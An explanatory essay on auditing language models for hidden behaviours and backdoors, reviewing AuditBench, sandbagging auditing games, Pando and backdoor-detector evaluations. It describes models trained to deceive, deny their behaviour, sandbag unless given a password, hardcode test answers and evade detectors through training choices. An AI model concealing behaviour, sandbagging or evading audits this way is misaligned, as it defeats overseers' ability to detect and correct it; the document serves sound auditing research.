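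Many of the behaviours planted in these games have no secret trigger, so finding them differs from detecting a backdoor. A model that flatters every user, for instance, does so in the first conversation. Other behaviours appear only in narrow conditions, such as when the user works for a particular company, and these are close to backdoors. The auditor mostly has to identify the payload, but if the behaviour depends on a condition, the auditor usually has to find that condition to see the behaviour at all.

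### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, the largest of these tests, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user or promote themselves in most conversations. Others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers.

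They planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and the model learned to act as the documents describe.

When asked, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained the models to deny it, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used conversations in which a language model had rewritten the confessions. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of preventing confession, there were four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.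 An error in the KTO data made some of the first models write fake user replies, so the researchers retrained them and repeated the experiments. The success rates below are from the corrected models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. The benchmark doesn't measure false positives, because every model had a planted behaviour and a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counted as a success.

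Three of the black-box tools change what the target model has to write. Prefilling fixes the first words of its answer, user persona sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion gives it raw text to continue, without chat formatting. Each of these tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once. A fourth black-box tool provided conversations from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent.

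Three of the five white-box tools (a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle) described the target model's activations on 50 fixed prompts. The other two steered the model while it answered, one towards honesty and the other towards the state that a confession-inducing prefill produces.

| Tool added to chat | Access | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
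| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded black-box tools performed best overall. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the white-box tools. On models trained on transcripts and then fine-tuned the same way, it changed by less than a percentage point. On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on transcripts.

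These averages understate the value of white-box access because one of the five tools, steering towards honesty, made results worse. It lowered success by 11 points even on the class where white-box tools did best, so the other four must have averaged about 51% there. By the same calculation, those four averaged about 3 points above chat alone over all 56 models. Scaffolded text completion was still far ahead, with 86.6% on that class.

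No tool helped much on the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

The benchmark includes no white-box tool that uses a model's internals without interpreting them, so it can't separate the benefit of interpretation from the benefit of access to the internals. The comparison may also be unfair because a helper model varied the inputs for the scaffolded tools, while the tools that read activations used fixed prompts.

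### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, they put a tool's outputs into a single prompt and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that had been told the behaviour assessed whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

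Agents often didn't use a tool that would have worked. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents had prefilling, they often chose opening words the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding removes much of this problem because the agent no longer has to think of good inputs or keep trying new ones.

A tool can also distract the agent from a better strategy. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many messages as agents with chat alone. They more often found that the target deferred to users who were wrong, a behaviour that Petri's long conversations brought out (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone). But they found a concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64 runs, compared with 60). Steering towards honesty misled agents more directly, because the steered models often admitted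 to faults they didn't have.

Other agents drew the wrong conclusion even though they had the right evidence. For a model that hardcodes test answers, the autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model's solutions were real. The judge in the second static test had an easier task because it already knew the answer and only had to recognise evidence for it.

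White-box tools helped in one case, where the target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and fine-tuned not to confess, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with the activation oracle. Two black-box tools, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, raised this to 15 each. Knowing the general subject was enough, because the agent could then ask about particular laws. However, this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop and tune their tools, so the tools may work less well on a new model.

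The result was different for the planted behaviour most like a backdoor, in which the model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally. The user's employer therefore works as a trigger. Chat alone rarely revealed this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, which has the target write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar leak when it makes a chat model write user messages. In AuditBench the leak occurred even though transcript training scored only the assistant's messages and so never trained the model to write the users' lines.

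### The hidden-objective game

AuditBench builds on an earlier game for human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal the goal of exploiting errors in the reward models that score answers during training. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

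Researchers can run an AI agent from scratch as many times as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. Single agents solved the game only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.

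Anthropic concluded that interpretability and the training-data search were the key tools for winning the game. This is better evidence for interpretability than most of the AuditBench results, but the researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate may be inflated. A buyer who downloads a model seldom has its training data, and so usually couldn't use the training-data search.

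A different Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The two agents were tested on different behaviours, so their success rates don't show which approach is better. The second agent also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review.

### Secrets that a model can be made to tell

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compares black-box and white-box tools on models that keep three kinds of secret. The Taboo models, later used to test activation oracles, give hints about a word without ever writing it. The second kind of model follows a Base64-encoded instruction in the prompt but won't reveal it. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it.

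The auditor was a small language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It saw one exchange with the target and one tool's output, then guessed the secret. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and autoencoders generally improved its guesses. To check whether the improvement came from the planted secret, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original model. This didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

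They then used prompts that asked for the secret directly, which the targets usually refused to answer.

| Secret | Auditor's task | Prefilling and user persona sampling | Logit lens and autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | One guess | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |
| An encoded instruction | Five guesses | Over 90% success | Better than the exchange alone, but well behind |
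| The user's gender | One guess from two options | Over 90% success | Better than the exchange alone, but well behind |

The white-box tools had less information to work with on these prompts. A model can refuse a question without first retrieving the secret, so the secret is often missing from the activations during a refusal. Prefilling avoids the refusal by making the model continue an answer that already begins with "My secret is", where the most natural continuation is the secret.

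Prefilling was much weaker on the Taboo models because their training had suppressed one particular English word. It worked notably better when Cywiński and colleagues combined it with a request for the word in another language. The failure was therefore partly due to how the question was asked, and it doesn't show a limit on black-box methods.

### The sandbagging games

Black-box methods did much worse on models that hide an ability. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability in a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, since the unwanted behaviour is the default and the password turns it off.

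The red team trained the two sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. It also gave two of the three benign models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to provoke false positives. The auditors, called the blue team, had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. They needed to assign at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model.

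In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run linear probes for deception. The probes required some white-box access, but the team based its verdicts mainly on the transcripts and prompts. In phase two, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
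| Oak | Sandbagger on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's only correct verdict in phase one was on Oak, and that was partly luck. The team suspected that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking test, which was true, but it was most confident about a set of reasoning tasks on which Oak wasn't sandbagging. It also said Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing. These layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

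The blue team's probes, trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. The probes failed on Oak, and later analysis found that their scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had the password.

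Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was the most effective method. If a model has hidden an ability, one demonstration may be enough to restore it. Cedar's scores rose sharply after this training. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking test, where Taylor and colleagues later measured a gain of about 35 points. But a demonstration can also teach a benign model something. The team remained suspicious of Baobab, which was benign, because it gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

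The best method in these games, fine-tuning, requires access to the weights but no interpretation of them, so it is a white-box method but not an interpretability-based one. The games are also a harder test for black-box methods than for probes, because the rules let the red team train its models against the black-box checks it expected but not against white-box detectors. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team used only black-box methods. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three benign models.

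### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may make interpretability tools look more useful than they would be on ordinary models. Karvonen and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the names of a function's inputs misled Gemma-3-27B when it explained the function. It gave the wrong range for the output in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

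An AI investigator found thousands of such behaviours in real user conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The researchers turned the results into claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Other AI agents then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some of these agents could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder up to five times.

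None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it didn't change when an AI agent spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. The agents used the tools, but the cases in which a tool misled them offset those in which it helped.

The tools usually identified both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the true claims. An auditor who can send prompts can do better by making the edit and observing the result. The experiment excluded this because it would have revealed the answer, so it measures what the tools add to reading a transcript, not what they add to a black-box investigation.

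Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether interpretability is especially useful for generating hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But an auditor looking for a dormant backdoor has no strange behaviour to describe, so a tool that helps find where to look could be more valuable in that case.

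### Why the results differ

Tools can add little when a model shows its behaviour openly. In AuditBench, chat alone reliably revealed flattery and self-promotion. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two benign models. Special tools matter for behaviours that ordinary conversation misses, but tools that read activations can help only if the auditor's prompts activate something related to the behaviour. The opposition to AI regulation left traces on generic prompts, but the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers apparently left none that the agent could use. A backdoor with a rare trigger is more likely to resemble the second case.

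The training method can change which tools look best. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% and 82.6% of behaviours in the two classes of document-trained models, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it found only about 31% in the transcript-trained ones. Models that learned a behaviour from plain text about PRISM-4 tend to produce more such text. This tendency comes from the training format and may not appear in a model that acquired its behaviour another way. White-box tools benefit from similar artefacts. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without unrelated conversations, and the white-box tools were unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data, in line with Minder and colleagues' warning about narrow fine-tuning.

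The auditor also needs to know what to prompt for. Prefilling succeeded when the secret was a fact that could complete a sentence and the auditor knew there was a secret. The sandbagging models had no such fact, and attempts to make them incriminate themselves worked no better than on the benign models. The blue team still knew which tasks the models might be failing on purpose, though, and could obtain a correct answer to train them on. An auditor searching for an unknown backdoor may have no sentence for the model to complete and no task on which to test for hidden ability.

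## What makes a baseline fair?

In AuditBench, the white-box tools look more useful when compared with chat alone than with scaffolded text completion, the strongest black-box tool. The relevant comparison depends on what researchers want to show.

### From the claim to the baseline

Researchers who claim that access to a model's internals helps have to beat the best black-box method. To support a claim that interpretation helps, they have to beat the best method that has the same access but doesn't use interpretation.

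*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, an essay by one of the developers of the autoencoder technique SHIFT, asks interpretability researchers to beat other methods "in a fair fight". For example, a technique that uses white-box access and some data about honesty to make a model more honest should be compared with telling the model to be honest, putting the data in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the data. The essay also asks that the goal not refer to interpretability. Finding a backdoor meets this condition, but finding the circuit that implements a behaviour doesn't, because only interpretability methods can attempt it. Benchmarks such as *MIB* (2025), which scores methods on how faithfully they locate circuits and causal variables, can therefore rank interpretability methods but can't show that an auditor needs one.

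An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose four methods search the same set of backdoored models.

| Method | Backdoors found | Gain over previous row | Source of the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A single prompt | 35% | | |
| Tuned black-box search | 65% | 30 points | Effort spent on the baseline |
| Uninterpreted gradient method | 75% | 10 points | Access |
| Interpretability tool | 80% | 5 points | Interpretation |

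Of the 45-point gain between the first and last rows, 30 points come from a better black-box search, 10 from access and 5 from interpretation. A paper that compared only those two rows would attribute all 45 points to interpretability.

This breakdown assumes that each step adds the same number of points whether or not the others are taken, which may not be true. Suppose that adding gradients to the single prompt, without any tuning, would have raised its score from 35% to 60%. Access would then add 25 points without tuning but only 10 with it. Researchers can check for this by testing access both with and without tuning. The gain with tuning is usually the more useful figure, because tuning a search is easier than persuading a company to hand over its weights.

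The averages also don't show which backdoors each method finds. If the black-box search finds the backdoors in 65 of 100 models and the interpretability tool finds them in 80, the tool could find as few as 15 that the search misses, or as many as 35. In the second case, the two methods together would find all 100. An auditor who can run both should care more about this overlap than about which method has the higher average.

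### Controlling what prompting can reveal

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around the elicitation confounder, the danger that a white-box tool gets credit for something a prompt could have revealed. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each input has ten named fields, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

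A third of the models were trained to explain their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to confidently describe a false rule based on different fields. An AI auditor then saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions. In some conditions, it also saw one tool's output on those inputs. The auditor wrote down a rule, and another model applied it to 90 new inputs. Every condition used the same examples and the same two AI models, so only the tool output varied.

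When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps paths of influence between internal features, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the scores measure. Gradient scores tended to reflect the fields that drove the decision, while the other tools' scores mostly reflected which fields were present and their values.

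Gradient attribution is a borderline case of interpretation, because it ranks input fields by influence without assigning a meaning to anything inside the network. The autoencoder method also used gradients, in its case to choose which features to show the auditor, and it added written labels to those features. The labelled features did not reliably help the auditor. In this benchmark, white-box access helped a little, and describing the network's internals in words added no further benefit.

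Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the observed inputs and decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures, in nats, how much W reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y. If the explanation already determines the decision, I is zero and no tool can help. Above zero, the limit is loose. An output that carries 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a coin toss, could still add up to 5 points. The limit also assumes a perfect predictor. A real auditor may benefit from a tool that contains no new information but puts existing evidence in a more convenient form.

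The benchmark gives black-box auditors less access than they would have in practice. They can't choose their inputs, so they can't change one field at a time and see how the decision changes, which would give them information similar to a gradient. Unlike most backdoors, the benchmark's rules also apply to every input.

### What to match and what to report

Prior knowledge of the backdoor can affect results more than the choice of method. In *ToxScreen*, for example, only the black-box look-up had a list that included the planted trigger, so comparing it with the gradient searches mainly measures the value of that list. A fair comparison either gives every method the same clues about the trigger, payload and target class, or tests each method with and without them.

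Having a reference model is another advantage that researchers often confuse with white-box access, but a black-box auditor can query a reference model too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes one method of each kind. Its white-box method keeps only the largest direction of change in each weight matrix, and its black-box method amplifies the differences between the two models' logits during text generation. Because both methods use a reference model, comparing them is more informative than comparing a white-box method that has the original model with a black-box method that doesn't.

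Weight classifiers need dozens of labelled example models, which take a lot of compute to train. If one method uses these models, the methods compared with it should also have their thresholds and settings chosen using them. A paper whose results depend on such models should also report the compute used to train them.

Queries and computing time are harder to equalise, because a black-box method may need hundreds of queries to estimate what a white-box method computes in one backward pass. Allowing both the same number of queries would favour the white-box method, while allowing the same computing time might favour the black-box one, so it's better to report performance at several budgets of each. If a black-box search matches the white-box method after ten times as many queries, access to the model's internals makes detection more efficient but isn't required for it.

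Results tables rarely show how much effort went into tuning each method. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their autoencoder and activation-oracle tools needed several stages of filtering, because the raw output was too long and noisy for an agent to use. An untuned version of either tool would have represented white-box methods poorly, just as prefilling without scaffolding represented black-box methods poorly. Researchers should report how many versions of each method they tried and exclude the models they used for tuning from the final test.

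A fair comparison also needs to score every method on the same task. One detector may return the probability that a model has a backdoor, another a suspected trigger, and a third a list of words. Scoring them by how highly they rank the target word favours methods that produce words. It is fairer to give each output to the same auditor and score the auditor's final answer, as AuditBench and *Pando* do, though the result then depends partly on how well that auditor uses each tool. The definition of success also shouldn't depend on exact wording. A test that looks only for "I am sorry" would miss the same refusal if it began with "We are sorry".

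### Controls and false alarms

A detector can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose, in another invented example, that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of the original models they came from. If it also flags 60% of copies of the originals fine-tuned on harmless data, it is mostly detecting fine-tuning.

Different controls expose different mistakes of this kind.

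| Clean control | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| The original model | Flagging weaknesses that existed before the attack |
| A model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples | Flagging fine-tuning in general |
| A model that saw the trigger in training but always with normal answers | Flagging words because they were in the training data |
| A model that openly specialises in the payload's subject | Flagging a legitimate purpose |
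| A network with random weights | Seeing patterns that come from the tool or the input |

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the third control and found that two of their apparent detections were false. The last control comes from research on saliency maps. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* describes a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues where the maps looked just as convincing for an untrained network as for a trained one. Maps that seemed to show a network attending to a bird's eye and beak may have shown little more than the edges in the image.

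Auditing games need controls as well. In AuditBench, an agent makes ten guesses, and common faults such as flattery are natural guesses. If agents guessed "flattery" in half of their audits of an unmodified model, guessing it equally often for a flattering model would not show that they had detected the flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent can find a real fault and get no credit for it.

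A fair comparison should also use the same false positive rate for every detector. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors on 140 text classifiers from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion, and Meta Classifier uses statistics of the weights, so all three are uninterpreted white-box methods.

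| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

DBS and Meta Classifier caught the same share of backdoored models, but DBS raised about 12 false alarms on the 70 clean ones and Meta Classifier raised none. To compare them fairly, researchers would set each detector's threshold on separate clean models so that it flags, say, 5% of them, and then compare detection rates. A lower false-alarm target requires many more clean models. Even with no false alarms on 70 models, a detector's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

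### How the training recipe changes detection

Benchmark designers usually plant backdoors with settings that make them effective and quick to train. An attacker has different priorities, because training happens only once and a trigger that works most of the time may be good enough. Yan and colleagues therefore varied how intensively a model learned the backdoor. They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for sentiment classification and hate speech detection. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual grammatical structure.

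| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Moderate (the default) | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Trigger works 70% of the time |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | After 200 passes through the data |

In 12 of 18 settings (two tasks, three triggers and three detectors), both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. On the hate speech task, changing the training intensity could lower Meta Classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and Meta Classifier, and conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. Some detectors also failed with moderate training, the default. PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained sentiment models, although it had caught 81% of backdoored models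 in the TrojAI round.

Yan and colleagues explain the failures by examining one trigger closely. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so a gradient search had no slope to follow. The same training moved the weights far from those of the example models, so Meta Classifier misclassified the model. After conservative training, the search still had a slope, but the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that reached the trigger might fail to recognise it. This last explanation is less certain than the result, because with a trigger that works 70% of the time, an average loss of 5.0 would require the model to give the attacker's label a probability below one in a million on a typical failure.

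The main experiment shows that one detector's score can depend heavily on a choice the attacker controls. It can't show which of the three detectors is best, because it measured detection only on backdoored models. The models were also small classifiers, and the experiment included no black-box or interpretability-based detector. Either kind might be sensitive to training intensity. For example, a backdoor that barely works might leave few readable features and be less likely to appear in sampled text.

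Testing a detector on backdoors made with the same recipe used to develop it gives too generous an estimate of its performance. A better test holds out entire categories of triggers, payloads, ways of planting the backdoor and training intensities. TrojAI's round 13 did part of this by using unfamiliar triggers, and a weight classifier that had done well in earlier rounds fell to chance. Yan and colleagues suggest adding several training intensities to the example models. This should help with those intensities, but a fair test would still need some that the detector's developers hadn't seen.

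### The argument over AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models not to confess, using conversations in which prompts or prefills had drawn out a confession. When they announced AuditBench on a forum, a commenter wrote that they had previously thought it slightly unfair to train models against black-box methods but not white-box ones. White-box tools mostly did not outperform black-box ones even with this advantage, which the commenter considered meaningful evidence against using white-box tools for auditing. The commenter was also surprised that the training had hurt white-box tools as much as black-box ones.

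The white-box tools had less of an advantage than this argument suggests. The researchers trained the models to resist prompts and prefills, but not user persona sampling or text completion, and scaffolded versions of the latter two took the top two places. Scaffolded prefilling, which the models were trained to resist, came third, so the argument still has some force. The training could also have affected white-box tools directly. One of them steered the model with a direction computed from prefills that had produced confessions, and the models had been trained to resist such prefills.

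AuditBench did not test a white-box method that uses a model's internals without interpreting them, so it provides weaker evidence about the value of access or interpretation than about which tool to choose. It is good evidence that an auditor who can use only one of the tools it tested should choose a scaffolded black-box one.

Another commenter agreed with much of this but distinguished current white-box methods from white-box methods in general, which are very diverse and may be mostly unexplored. On this view, the result is evidence mostly against the tools in the benchmark and the idea that the field has made much progress, and is weaker evidence against the possibility that a very different white-box method would work.

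Other experiments support this distinction. Fine-tuning on a correct answer was the best method in the sandbagging games, and gradient attribution helped in *Pando*, but AuditBench tested neither. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* later applied natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to AuditBench models. One method for selecting which words to keep did no better overall than random selection, though it held up better on models with the strongest training against confession. These tests measured the quality of the tool's output, so they don't show whether an agent would do better with it.

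Despite this distinction, each failure of a serious attempt should lower expectations for the next tool in the class, as the second commenter accepted. If someone initially considers every success rate for new white-box tools equally likely, their rough estimate for the next tool starts at 50% and falls to 1/7, or about 14%, after five failures. However, the five white-box tools in AuditBench weren't independent attempts. Three described activations on the same kind of generic prompt, and all five depended on the same agent. If they amount to only two independent attempts, the estimate is 25%. The same reasoning applies to black-box methods, whose best version may not exist yet either.

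A third comment, based on a conversation with the researchers, gave three reasons why chat alone did so well. Training against confession worked on only some behaviours, models have trouble hiding a behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and ten guesses make success fairly easy. When chat finds a behaviour almost every time, other tools have little room to do better, which shrinks the average differences between tools. For backdoors, a more relevant comparison would cover only behaviours that chat usually misses.

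### How much a small difference means

AuditBench runs each tool 16 times on each model, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. With the autoencoder, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, so the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 25% to 75%. With chat alone, it succeeded once in 16 runs, which gives an interval of roughly 0% to 30%. The intervals overlap slightly, but an exact test of the difference gives p = 0.02, so the autoencoder probably did help on this model. The agent succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle and 15 times with scaffolded prefilling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

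More runs on the same model wouldn't show whether the result applies to other models. If the 896 runs behind each tool's overall success rate were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But they come from only 56 models, and if all runs on a model had the same outcome, the margin would be 13 points. The actual margin is somewhere between, and the models share only 14 behaviours, which adds uncertainty. Testing every tool on the same models helps, because a hard model lowers every tool's score, so its effect partly cancels out when the tools are compared.

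The 5 points credited to interpretation in the invented example would be especially hard to confirm. If researchers tested the two white-box methods on separate sets of 100 models, the difference between 80% and 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take more than 500 models per method. Testing both methods on the same models might require fewer, depending on how often the methods disagree. Many backdoor experiments use a few dozen models at most, which is enough to detect a gap like the 30 points from baseline effort but not one of 5 points.

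### Sparse autoencoders on other tasks

Stronger baselines have repeatedly narrowed or removed the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders. For example, SHIFT tackles a classification problem in which a misleading clue is always present. The training data contains biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can learn gender instead of profession. SHIFT finds autoencoder features related to gender, has a person judge them, and switches them off. It beat the only suitable baseline its developers had thought of. The essay on fair fights, by a developer of SHIFT, reports that a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier, later proved competitive.

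*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* places much of the blame on the dataset. If individual words carry most of the information about gender, a method that only removes words can pass the test. Deleting words might fail on a subtler problem, but so might SHIFT. The essay therefore argues that SHIFT may be just "fancy token deletion" until somebody finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion doesn't.

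Baselines also caused a dispute over steering. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a method can make a language model include a given concept in its answers. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, and prompting beat both autoencoders and LoRA fine-tuning.

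Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues chose and labelled the autoencoder features badly. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose one of 20 steering strengths for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used the same strength for all features. With these changes, autoencoder steering came close to the published LoRA score on several sites. It still fell short of prompting, although prompting's lead in including the concept mostly disappeared.

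The improvement shows that careless tuning can make an interpretability method look worse than it is, just as it can with a baseline. But the comparison with LoRA isn't matched, because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The new method also used labelled posts. Researchers could test whether the autoencoder contributed anything beyond the labels by computing an ordinary steering vector from the same posts and tuning it over the same strengths.

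Sparse autoencoders have done better on other tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) mentions two applications where they seemed state of the art at the time: interpreting models of human preferences and preventing unwanted behaviour in a model's output. It also cites research in which they helped find better steering vectors.

Deleting gendered words and prompting for a concept both work because the researcher can name the concept in advance. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no words to delete and no concept to put in a prompt. Autoencoders might have an advantage in this case, since they can list features that nobody thought to look for. Evidence for this would be a backdoor that the auditor finds using labelled features, but that a tuned black-box search and an uninterpreted method using the same activations both miss.

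## Could stronger black-box detectors close the gaps?

Black-box methods sometimes outperform interpretability-based ones. In AuditBench, scaffolded black-box tools found more hidden behaviours than any tool that read or steered activations. White-box methods did better on other tasks, such as catching triggered images that STRIP spoils by blending them with other images, but better black-box methods might match them on some of those tasks.

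A black-box method can perform worse than an interpretability-based one because its developers tuned it poorly, because it lacks information that more or better-chosen queries would supply, or because no feasible number of queries would supply the information it needs. Better engineering can close the first two kinds of gap, but the third is permanent.

### Unused strength

The sampling tools in AuditBench did no better than plain chat until a helper model varied their inputs, which raised success by roughly 17 to 23 points without any new access. Petri, another of its black-box tools, might also have done better with instructions that covered more kinds of behaviour, but the benchmark did not test this. Its conversations started from 106 standard instructions, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that these mostly set up high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, whereas the planted behaviours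 included flattery and invented citations.

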